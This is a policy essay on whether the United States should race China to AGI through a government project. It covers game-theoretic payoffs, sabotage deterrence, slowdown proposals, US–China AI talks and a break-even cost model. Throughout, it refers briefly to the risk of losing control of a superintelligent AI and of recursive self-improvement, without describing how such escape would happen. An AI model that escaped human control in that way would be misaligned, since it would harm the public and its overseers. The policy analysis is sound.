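In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States then does better by holding back if

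10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Because this threshold is low, they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The threshold depends heavily on the scores, though. In the example, holding back alone scores only slightly worse than a race between both countries. If an American scored Chinese domination at −10 instead of 0, the United States would have to be about 58 percent sure of Chinese restraint before holding back itself. People who fear a Chinese superintelligence much more than a mutual race will reasonably ask for much better verification.

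Katzke and Futerman give another example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it should hold back if it puts China's chance below 10 percent. The choice can therefore depend on an estimate of Chinese intent and capability, even for someone who takes loss of control seriously.

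*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with scores that an advocate of racing might choose, then revises them. Only the order of the scores is meant to matter.

| Outcome | Advocate's scores | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
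| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

A mutual race scores lower because it would increase several independent risks, including war, misuse and loss of control. Making AI obey its developers would remove only some of these risks. A race would also undermine safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

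They doubt that the lead would be large enough to give a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country with today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. A rival could stay close by stealing models, since the labs' security is well short of what's needed to keep out a determined state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On their final scores, however, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). To refute the case for racing, they therefore also need their claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. If racing by the United States makes China race too, the United States scores 1 instead of 3. They warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it would convince Beijing that it had to race to avoid being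 dominated.

The two researchers later wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, so neither paper independently supports the other. The later paper presents war as less likely, because political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a country would be unlikely to attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. The risk of war would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win.

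### An invitation to sabotage

One can reject a crash project without expecting much trust between the two countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume rivalry and want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the use of AI, but they single out the USCC's proposal as dangerous. They argue that a desert compound would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack, and that a large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They also do not believe China would do nothing while a rival gained complete power over it.

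Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage instead, and call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A threatened state would start by spying on a project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, which would be hard to detect because training often goes wrong anyway. If that failed, it could openly hack a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data center. Burying the data center would take several more years and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They think the threat of such attacks would be enough to stop states from trying to dominate through AI.

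Just as China could threaten to sabotage a US project, the United States could threaten to sabotage a Chinese one, which gives Americans who fear Chinese AGI an alternative to building AGI first. But the threat has to be believable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might make large projects very hard to hack. That would leave only missiles, and a mistake about what was happening inside a data center could start a war. Sabotage also cannot undo better algorithms, so at best it would delay a project.

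It is also unclear why China would wait for a US government project before resorting to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the private labs' efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. If Beijing feared superintelligence as much as their theory requires, it would have reason to sabotage those labs now. Government control might still matter by removing any doubt that the work had a strategic purpose.

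### The case for going ahead anyway

Chinese labs wanted AGI without an American state project to prompt them. Liang Wenfeng was talking about it eighteen months before the USCC's recommendation, and American restraint would not necessarily change his plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They call that case unrealistic because a country can influence its rival. Their argument is persuasive for a Chinese crash program, which does not seem to exist yet, but less so for companies that have pursued AGI for years.

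An agreement to hold back would also have to be verified. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They cite research that found arms control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to build trust often reveal too many military secrets. That problem is smallest when a forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and takes place apart from the rest of the economy. They think developing superintelligence would qualify because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see.

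Satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are computing, and the same chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next. The US government also lacks a reliable count of China's domestic and smuggled chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with fewer chips. A treaty that had to rule out smaller programs as well as very large ones would need inspectors inside data centers.

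Many people who worry about losing control of AI still want a large American lead, because they think racing now would allow more caution later. Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead by pausing to make its systems safe. Amodei argued similarly in an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would hold either of them back.

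*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether Washington would use a lead to slow down, since the Trump administration has talked of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. The US lead is also only months, and a faster American program might not lengthen it. Still, a country that is barely ahead cannot slow down for long on its own, and critics of racing who offer no agreement with China have to explain what would happen when the lead ran out.

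### How Beijing has reacted so far

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips after the US export controls is the best evidence that American pressure can set off a Chinese crash program. But the controls took away something Chinese companies already needed. A US AGI project would not do that, so Beijing might feel less urgency, at least until it saw AGI as a military threat.

Chinese leaders have also reacted to the successes of private American companies, such as Google's AlphaGo and OpenAI's ChatGPT. This suggests that private labs are already provoking much of China's response, in which case a state project would add less to it than its critics fear.

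No comparable shift followed the USCC's recommendation, and China's Five-Year Plan sixteen months later barely mentioned AGI. This is only weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to a real program, because Congress has not funded the commission's proposal, and Chinese officials would presumably take a funded program more seriously than an advisory body's recommendation.

### Slowing down while keeping China behind

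By late 2026, the fear that China might reach AGI first had also become part of an argument for slowing down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

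Under his plan, the United States would seek to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls", two policies that people often treat as opposites. Anthropic has made the case for the controls at greater length, arguing that democracies have a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The controls are supposed to make slowing down less risky by keeping China from catching up in the meantime.

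A simple calculation shows how much time this might buy. Suppose China is six months behind and American labs slow to three quarters of the Chinese pace. China then gains a quarter of a month every month, so it draws level after

6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months

If Chinese labs rely on copying American models, a slowdown by American labs would slow them too, and the US lead would last longer. Otherwise, tighter chip controls could still slow them. If American labs stopped completely and China did not, the lead would last only six months.

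Amodei's proposal drew criticism from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. This objection is strong if China is trying to take the lead, but weaker if it is content to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models and winning through robots, drones and other applications. If that is right, modest safety rules would do little harm to the US position in the race, though the measured gap between the two countries' models is already less than a year.

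In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objected that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. A pause would therefore also test China's intentions, and would reveal much more about them than further study of the Five-Year Plan. It would hurt the United States if Beijing used the negotiations to catch up.

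### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Chinese text did not use it. Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

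On November 19 the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into how to define it. That is a serious gap, because an agreement to limit superintelligence would have to define it. They also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). This commitment would not stop either country from training a more powerful model.

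The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still went ahead with the talks. Beijing evidently did not see tighter controls as a reason to refuse talks on AI safety, which gives some support to Amodei's combination of controls and talks. Beijing might react differently to a program whose declared purpose was to build superintelligence first.

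## How much the case for a US project depends on judging China correctly

Whether a US project would be worth its cost depends on two separate facts about China: how committed the central government is to building AGI, and how close the country is to being able to build it. The government would count as committed if it put scarce resources such as chips, money and researchers behind one attempt, as Mao's government did for the atomic bomb. China would count as close if such an attempt had a serious chance of beating American companies to AGI, or of following too soon for those companies to use their lead.

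### Four cases

| | China is close | China is far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is committed | Gain: the project might hold a lead that private labs would lose. Cost: both sides rush, which makes accidents, sabotage and war likelier. | Gain: small, because the labs and chip controls would probably hold the lead anyway. Cost: money, and time that could have gone to safety work. |
| Beijing is not committed | Gain: insurance in case Beijing changes its mind. Cost: the project might change Beijing's mind, and Chinese labs could copy any model it sold. | Gain: almost none. Cost: money, and possibly a race with a country that had not entered one. |

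The evidence from 2026 puts China in the bottom row, though perhaps not permanently. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. China's column is harder to choose, since Chinese models are only months behind but China has far fewer chips.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman use a similar grid in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. They think the United States might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0" in only one world, where superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is racing. If China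 is racing but copying is easy, they see little security value in a single national champion, because rivals would soon have whatever it built.

The case for a US project depends partly on why China is close. If Chinese labs keep up mainly by copying, a faster American program gives them better models to copy. The project would help more if they keep up with their own chips and ideas.

Sullivan and Feldman also warn that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight". Although an American planner could take this as a reason to have a project ready, a crash project is meant to bring about that American success sooner, so by their account it could also trigger the Chinese race sooner.

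### A break-even model

A simple model can show how these judgments combine. The numbers in it are illustrations and not estimates. Let

- *i* be the chance that China makes a committed attempt at AGI
- *c* be the chance that such an attempt wins
- *L* be the loss to the United States if it does
- *r* be the share of that risk that a US project would remove
- *d* be the amount by which the project would raise *i*, by provoking Beijing
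- *a* be the added chance of a catastrophic accident, such as losing control of an AI, and *M* the cost of that accident
- *K* be the cost of the project itself

Without a project, the expected loss is *L* × *c* × *i*. With one, China is likelier to try but less likely to win, so the expected loss becomes *L* × *c* × (*i* + *d*) × (1 − *r*). The United States also takes on a cost of *a* × *M* + *K*. The project therefore pays if

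*L* × *c* × [*r* × *i* − *d* × (1 − *r*)] > *a* × *M* + *K*

Suppose that a Chinese win and a catastrophic accident would each be a loss of 100 units, and that the project would cost 1 unit. Let *c* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.02. The left side is then 20 × (0.5*i* − 0.05) and the right side is 3, so the project is worthwhile if *i* is above 0.4. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

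| Change | Project pays if *i* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Chinese attempt less likely to win (*c* = 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Chinese attempt very unlikely to win (*c* = 0.05) | No value is high enough |
| No added accident risk (*a* = 0) | 0.2 |
| More added accident risk (*a* = 0.05) | 0.7 |
| No provocation (*d* = 0) | 0.3 |
| Strong provocation (*d* = 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Project removes a quarter of the risk (*r* = 0.25) | 0.9 |
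| Project removes three quarters of it (*r* = 0.75) | 0.23 |

Intent and capability are multiplied, so certainty about one doesn't make up for a very low value of the other. Suppose *c* is 0.05 and China is certain to try, so the project can't make it more likely to try. The project then prevents only 2.5 units of expected loss, which is less than its cost of 3.

Views about accidents matter as much as views about China. Two officials might both put *i* at 0.5. If one thinks the project adds no accident risk and the other thinks it adds 5 percent, the first should support it and the second should oppose it. More evidence about China might not resolve their disagreement.

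High stakes also can't justify the project if the chance that Beijing will try is low enough. With the original numbers, the project makes a Chinese win more likely whenever *i* is below 0.1, however large *L* is. If *i* is 0.05, provocation triples it to 0.15. The project halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the overall risk of a Chinese win still rises by half. A tiny chance of a Chinese crash program can therefore justify an American one only if the American program would barely raise that chance.

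### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that a Chinese company might reach AGI without a state program. Suppose that Chinese labs have a 5 percent chance of winning if Beijing never commits, and that a US project would halve that risk too. The project is then worthwhile if *i* is above about 0.17, instead of 0.4. If a company's win would do only half as much damage as a win by the state, the threshold is 0.3. Either way, the case for the project depends less on the Politburo's aims than the original model suggests, and more on what labs like DeepSeek can do with the chips they have.

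American companies are also missing, although both *c* and *r* depend on them. They are already spending enormous sums to reach AGI first, so *r* includes only what government control would add. Government control might bring better security and a larger pool of chips. But researchers might quit rather than move to a secure site, and merging rival labs would take months. If these problems were bad enough, *r* could be close to zero or negative.

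Cheaper policies could also achieve much of what a project would. If *i* is 0.5, the project prevents 4 units of expected loss at a cost of 3, so it looks worthwhile. But if tighter lab security and chip controls cut *c* from 0.2 to 0.1, they would prevent 5 units by themselves. Adding a project would then prevent only 2 more, still at a cost of 3. It is therefore fairer to compare a project with these policies than with doing nothing.

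The model also leaves out timing. If AGI is only a year or two away, *r* is small because a project would start too late. If AGI is decades away, *c* could rise as China makes more chips, but the US would also have years to watch what China does before committing to a project. A project makes the most sense if AGI arrives between those two extremes.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad approaches under different assumptions about when AGI will arrive and how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend. International cooperation does best if AGI is further off and alignment is easier. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if AGI is near or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if cooperation looks unlikely. But if AGI is near, the advantage has to come from something that works quickly, which favors chip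 controls over a project that needs new sites and an act of Congress.

The model also assumes that Beijing can only respond by trying harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of games between the two countries, and later adds risks that build up as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. An American project might therefore push Beijing toward talks, or convince it that it could not win, and in either case *d* could be negative.

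The same is true of *a*. Merging the American labs would end the race among them, and Aschenbrenner thought a long lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. If both claims are right, a project could reduce the risk of an accident. But a project that began because China was close would be under pressure to use that time to go faster.

### How much the United States would lose

The thresholds above assume that a Chinese win would be as bad as a catastrophic accident. If it would be half as bad, the project is worthwhile only if *i* is above 0.7. If it would be twice as bad, an *i* of 0.25 is enough. A factor-of-two error in *L* therefore matters exactly as much as the same error in China's chance of winning.

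Aschenbrenner expects the loss to be enormous. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he finds it plausible that automated labor could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would "trounce" the others. Their robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

The leader's advantage depends on how long the follower goes without AGI. Suppose two economies of equal size grow by 3 percent a year, and AGI raises growth to 30 percent. If only one of them ever gets AGI, it will be about ten times as large as the other after ten years. If the second gets AGI six months after the first, the leader will be only about 12 percent larger, which is useful but not enough to let it dictate terms to a nuclear power.

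So *L* can be very large only if something keeps the follower from catching up. The leader could attack or suppress the follower, or the lead could grow on its own, a possibility that RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines. RAND starts from the observation that great technological leads have always eroded. Imitation, diffusion and diminishing returns ended Britain's monopoly on machinery and the United States' dominance in semiconductors.

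Two countries can have equally good models and get very different economic results from them. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps growing, because better AI leads to wider use and the profits pay for still better AI, until those behind can practically never catch up.

Compute could drive such a loop, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Even if a Chinese lab reached AGI a few months before American companies did, those companies could run their own at a much larger scale once they had it. Coming second by a few months is therefore probably less dangerous for the United States than for China. This is a reason to choose a lower *L* than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, as long as the American lead in chips lasts.

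CNAS assumes AGI will arrive and asks how it would shift power between the United States and China. It finds five ways: economic growth, influence over the information people around the world receive, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of all this. It expects each to have limits. AGI is worth using only if it performs particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. A state that had AGI but could not afford to run much of it might gain little at first.

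Unlike the other four, loss of control isn't something a country gains by winning. Americans would suffer if either China or an American project lost control of an AGI, so this risk can raise *M* as easily as *L*.

CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Most of *L* comes from the third phase, so a shorter third phase means a smaller loss unless the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot undo. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would shorten that phase and probably cost much less than a race. The phases could also be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. Nobody could then say when one side had won, and the model's single probability of winning would describe the contest poorly.

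The military part of *L* is the hardest to judge. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers several possible "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent or a way to find all its nuclear weapons. It accepts that these would transform war, but argues that they would leave in place, and might even worsen, some of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military strength into political results. Aschenbrenner himself compared the advantage to the one the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won that war in about six weeks, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Removing him had not been the coalition's stated aim, but a country that hopes to dominate China through AGI would need more than a battlefield victory.

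CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* similarly argues that winning an AI race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. A government therefore needs a "theory of victory", an account of how its AI would lead to something it wants, such as profit or success in war. The paper describes six such theories. The USCC's 2024 recommendation did not include a theory of victory for AGI.

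Some people doubt that either side can get far enough ahead for the race to matter. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers a lead large enough for hegemony unlikely, because it would take a breakthrough that the winner could keep to itself. It adds that even many bullish researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself faster than humans could. That doubt now looks weak, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The argument about keeping a breakthrough secret is stronger, because Chinese labs have so far reproduced American breakthroughs within months.

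A Chinese win could also do damage gradually. Anthropic describes a scenario where China catches up with or overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models enable large-scale automated repression. This is more plausible than conquest, but it comes from wide use of Chinese AI over many years, and the United States would do little to prevent it by reaching AGI a few months earlier. Anthropic itself proposes closing the loopholes through which China gets compute.

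*L* could still be large. Past leads eroded in technologies that people had to improve, and we can't be sure the same would happen if the leader's AI did the improving. But someone who wants a project because losing would be catastrophic needs a reason to think that the follower could not catch up.

### Which policies depend on the China premise

Some policies make sense only if China is committed and close, while others are worthwhile whatever Beijing wants. The table lists them from most to least dependent on the China premise.

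| Policy | What has to be true of China |
|---|---|
| A crash project to build AGI first | Beijing is committed or soon will be, China is close, and it isn't keeping up mainly by copying |
| Sabotage of a Chinese project | A dangerous project exists and American spies can identify it |
| A standby plan to pool American chips | Beijing might commit later |
| Export controls | China would use advanced chips in harmful ways and can't soon replace them |
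| Talks on limits and accidents | China's AI is powerful enough for its restraint to matter |
| Better security at American labs | Very little, since other states and criminals steal too |
| Monitoring of foreign AI | Nothing, since the purpose is to find out |
| Safety research | Nothing |

Sullivan and Feldman suggest choosing the most likely world as a base case and then asking which policies work in several worlds, which are reversible, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. A crash project does badly on all three tests. It suits only one of their eight worlds. Congress could cancel it, but Beijing would still know that it had begun. The project might also prompt China to start racing if it had not been doing so already.

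The case for export controls depends partly on judging China correctly. Supporters don't have to show that Beijing wants AGI, and for many of them the Chinese military's interest in Nvidia chips for weapons and command systems is reason enough. But China's chipmaking ability does matter, because the controls lose most of their value once China can make enough good chips of its own, and they encourage it to try.

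The case for lab security depends a little on China, because labs need stronger protection against more capable adversaries, and Chinese intelligence is among the most capable. But a stolen model would also be dangerous if another state or a criminal group had it. According to Lawfare, Congress has already directed the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, in Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Guidance is much cheaper than moving the labs' research to a government site, though it probably does less to stop a determined spy.

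Safety research is useful whoever builds AGI, and it could also strengthen the case for a US project. In the break-even model, eliminating the project's added accident risk lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. People who favor racing therefore have a reason to fund safety research first, because its success would weaken one of their opponents' best arguments.

Several RAND researchers have looked for policies that depend less on judging China correctly. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible national strategies and identifies "no-regret steps" the government could start with. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive strategy. A power grid that can withstand AI-assisted hacking is useful against independent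 hackers as well as those working for the Chinese government.

### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

In 2026 RAND proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action" for a government that does not know which of these worlds it is in. The government would spend money now so that the United States can still choose between very different policies later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the strategy in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

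The spending would go to four areas. The first covers safety research, tools to preserve human control, and preparing society for disruption. The second is a security system for AI that would assess the capabilities of frontier models at home and abroad, track compute, and verify international agreements. The third is an overhaul of the national security agencies. The fourth covers better information about AI for citizens, companies and officials, along with emergency plans.

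RAND describes seven strategies that the United States might need. "Dominance", in which the country leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's, is the closest to the USCC's proposal. "Co-development" is at the other extreme, with the United States building safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, using pooled compute and shared governance. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments, independent testing and incident reports, while "acceleration" leaves safety to markets and rapid improvement.

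The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous AI or help people survive it. Under a "moratorium", the world would verifiably halt development above certain thresholds. Under "deterrence", the United States would halt its own most advanced work and prevent, or if necessary destroy, foreign programs. If all else fails, "continuity of society" would preserve some people in scattered, self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI attack.

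The choice of strategy depends on five uncertainties: how near dangerous AI is, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programs. Seeking dominance, for example, might make sense if the United States could gain a decisive advantage and keep it.

Whether Beijing is racing is not one of the five in Clark's account, but it matters indirectly, since a China determined to build superintelligence would not agree to hold back. Still, the US government could start on all four areas without first deciding what Beijing wants. That is the strategy's main appeal to anyone unconvinced by either side of the debate about China.

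One drawback of keeping options open is the cost. Clark concludes that even this requires the United States to spend a lot of money, but gives no figure, so it's impossible to say whether the strategy would cost more or less than a crash project.

Keeping every option open may also be difficult, because preparing to suppress foreign AI programs would make it harder to persuade China to develop superintelligence jointly. Beijing would see the preparations but not know which option Washington meant to choose. This is a milder form of the security dilemma that a declared race would create.

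"Freedom of Action" is a better answer to uncertainty about China than to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, because the government's options won't stay open indefinitely. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a government that waits for the uncertainties to clear will in practice get whatever the private labs produce. Clark thinks American policy already looks mostly like acceleration, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

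In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different response to uncertainty. They think an all-out race would itself endanger the United States, and they look to developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missiles on submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want to make American AI similarly resilient, so that the country could withstand a rival's breakthrough or attack without striking early or giving up its own progress. In the break-even model, their strategy reduces *L* instead of *i* or *c*, so misjudging China in either direction does less harm.

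### What better intelligence would be worth

The break-even model can also put a rough value on knowing what China will do. Take an official who puts *i* at 0.4, so that starting the project and doing nothing look equally good. Now suppose that a perfect source could reveal whether China is going to make a committed attempt. If the answer is no, the official does nothing and loses nothing. If it is yes, the project prevents 10 units of loss and costs 3, for a gain of 7. Before anyone knows the answer, the source is worth

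0.4 × 7 = 2.8 units

That is almost three times the cost of the project. The same source would be worth only 0.7 to an official who puts *i* at 0.1, because the answer would probably not change the official's decision.

Advocates of a project can object that the answer might come too late. Suppose waiting means the project removes only 30 percent of the risk instead of 50. If the answer is yes, the gain is then 3 units, so waiting is worth 1.2 to the official whose initial estimate was 0.4. That is still better than starting at once, which is worth nothing on average. Starting at once is better if *i* is above about 0.57. If AGI is so near that a late project would remove less than 15 percent of the risk, a late project would not be worth starting, and the official has to decide without the answer. The argument for a project as insurance is therefore good if a Chinese attempt is already likely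 or if time is very short, but if time is very short, even a project that starts immediately might not finish.

Some facts about China are easier to learn than others. Outsiders can test a public model in days. They can estimate chip production, though sometimes with large errors. Xi Jinping's views on AGI are much harder to learn, and they could change.

A large attempt to build AGI would leave physical traces, however, so monitoring China's capabilities also gives some evidence of its intent. CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI and important capability thresholds in frontier models. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track how fast AI advances, how quickly rivals reproduce those advances and how Chinese investment shifts, and to keep updating the odds of each of their eight worlds. Moving tens of thousands of chips from several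 Chinese companies to one site, along with the researchers who know how to use them, would be better evidence of a crash program than any statement in a Five-Year Plan.

How sure the government needs to be about China's progress depends on what it plans to do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that knowledge of a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a preventive war, partly because no clear threshold separates superintelligence from what comes before it. He prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Much weaker evidence would justify updating a standby plan or tightening security at a lab, since a mistake there would do relatively little harm.

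Even the best intelligence on China would not help estimate every number in the model. The chance of losing control of an American AGI and whether a lead would grow by itself are technical questions, and Americans could learn more about both by studying their own labs.

Congress has asked for part of the necessary assessment. In July 2025, Senator Rounds's bill *S. 2604* (2025) called for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that by December the annual defense bill had a broader name for such a body, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

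The final law, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, and it must meet at least every three months. Its tasks include assessing how adversaries may use AI in the future, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, develop defenses against hostile AI, and write policies for the Pentagon's own use of systems more advanced than any today. The law doesn't require the committee to build AGI or to plan a project to build it.

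This mandate covers much of what the USCC left out in 2024, when it recommended racing to AGI without discussing whether China wanted it. But Section 1535 does not define AGI, so the committee has to choose a definition before it can say whether China is pursuing it. The committee is also supposed to estimate how much money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon needs for AI, which gives it a stake in what it finds about China. Congress should get a second assessment of China from outside the Pentagon.

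The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part but may put the rest in a classified annex, which would probably contain the best evidence about Chinese intentions. The committee's mandate expires on December 31, 2027. Unless Congress renews it, the Pentagon will no longer be required to look for changes in Beijing's plans after that date.
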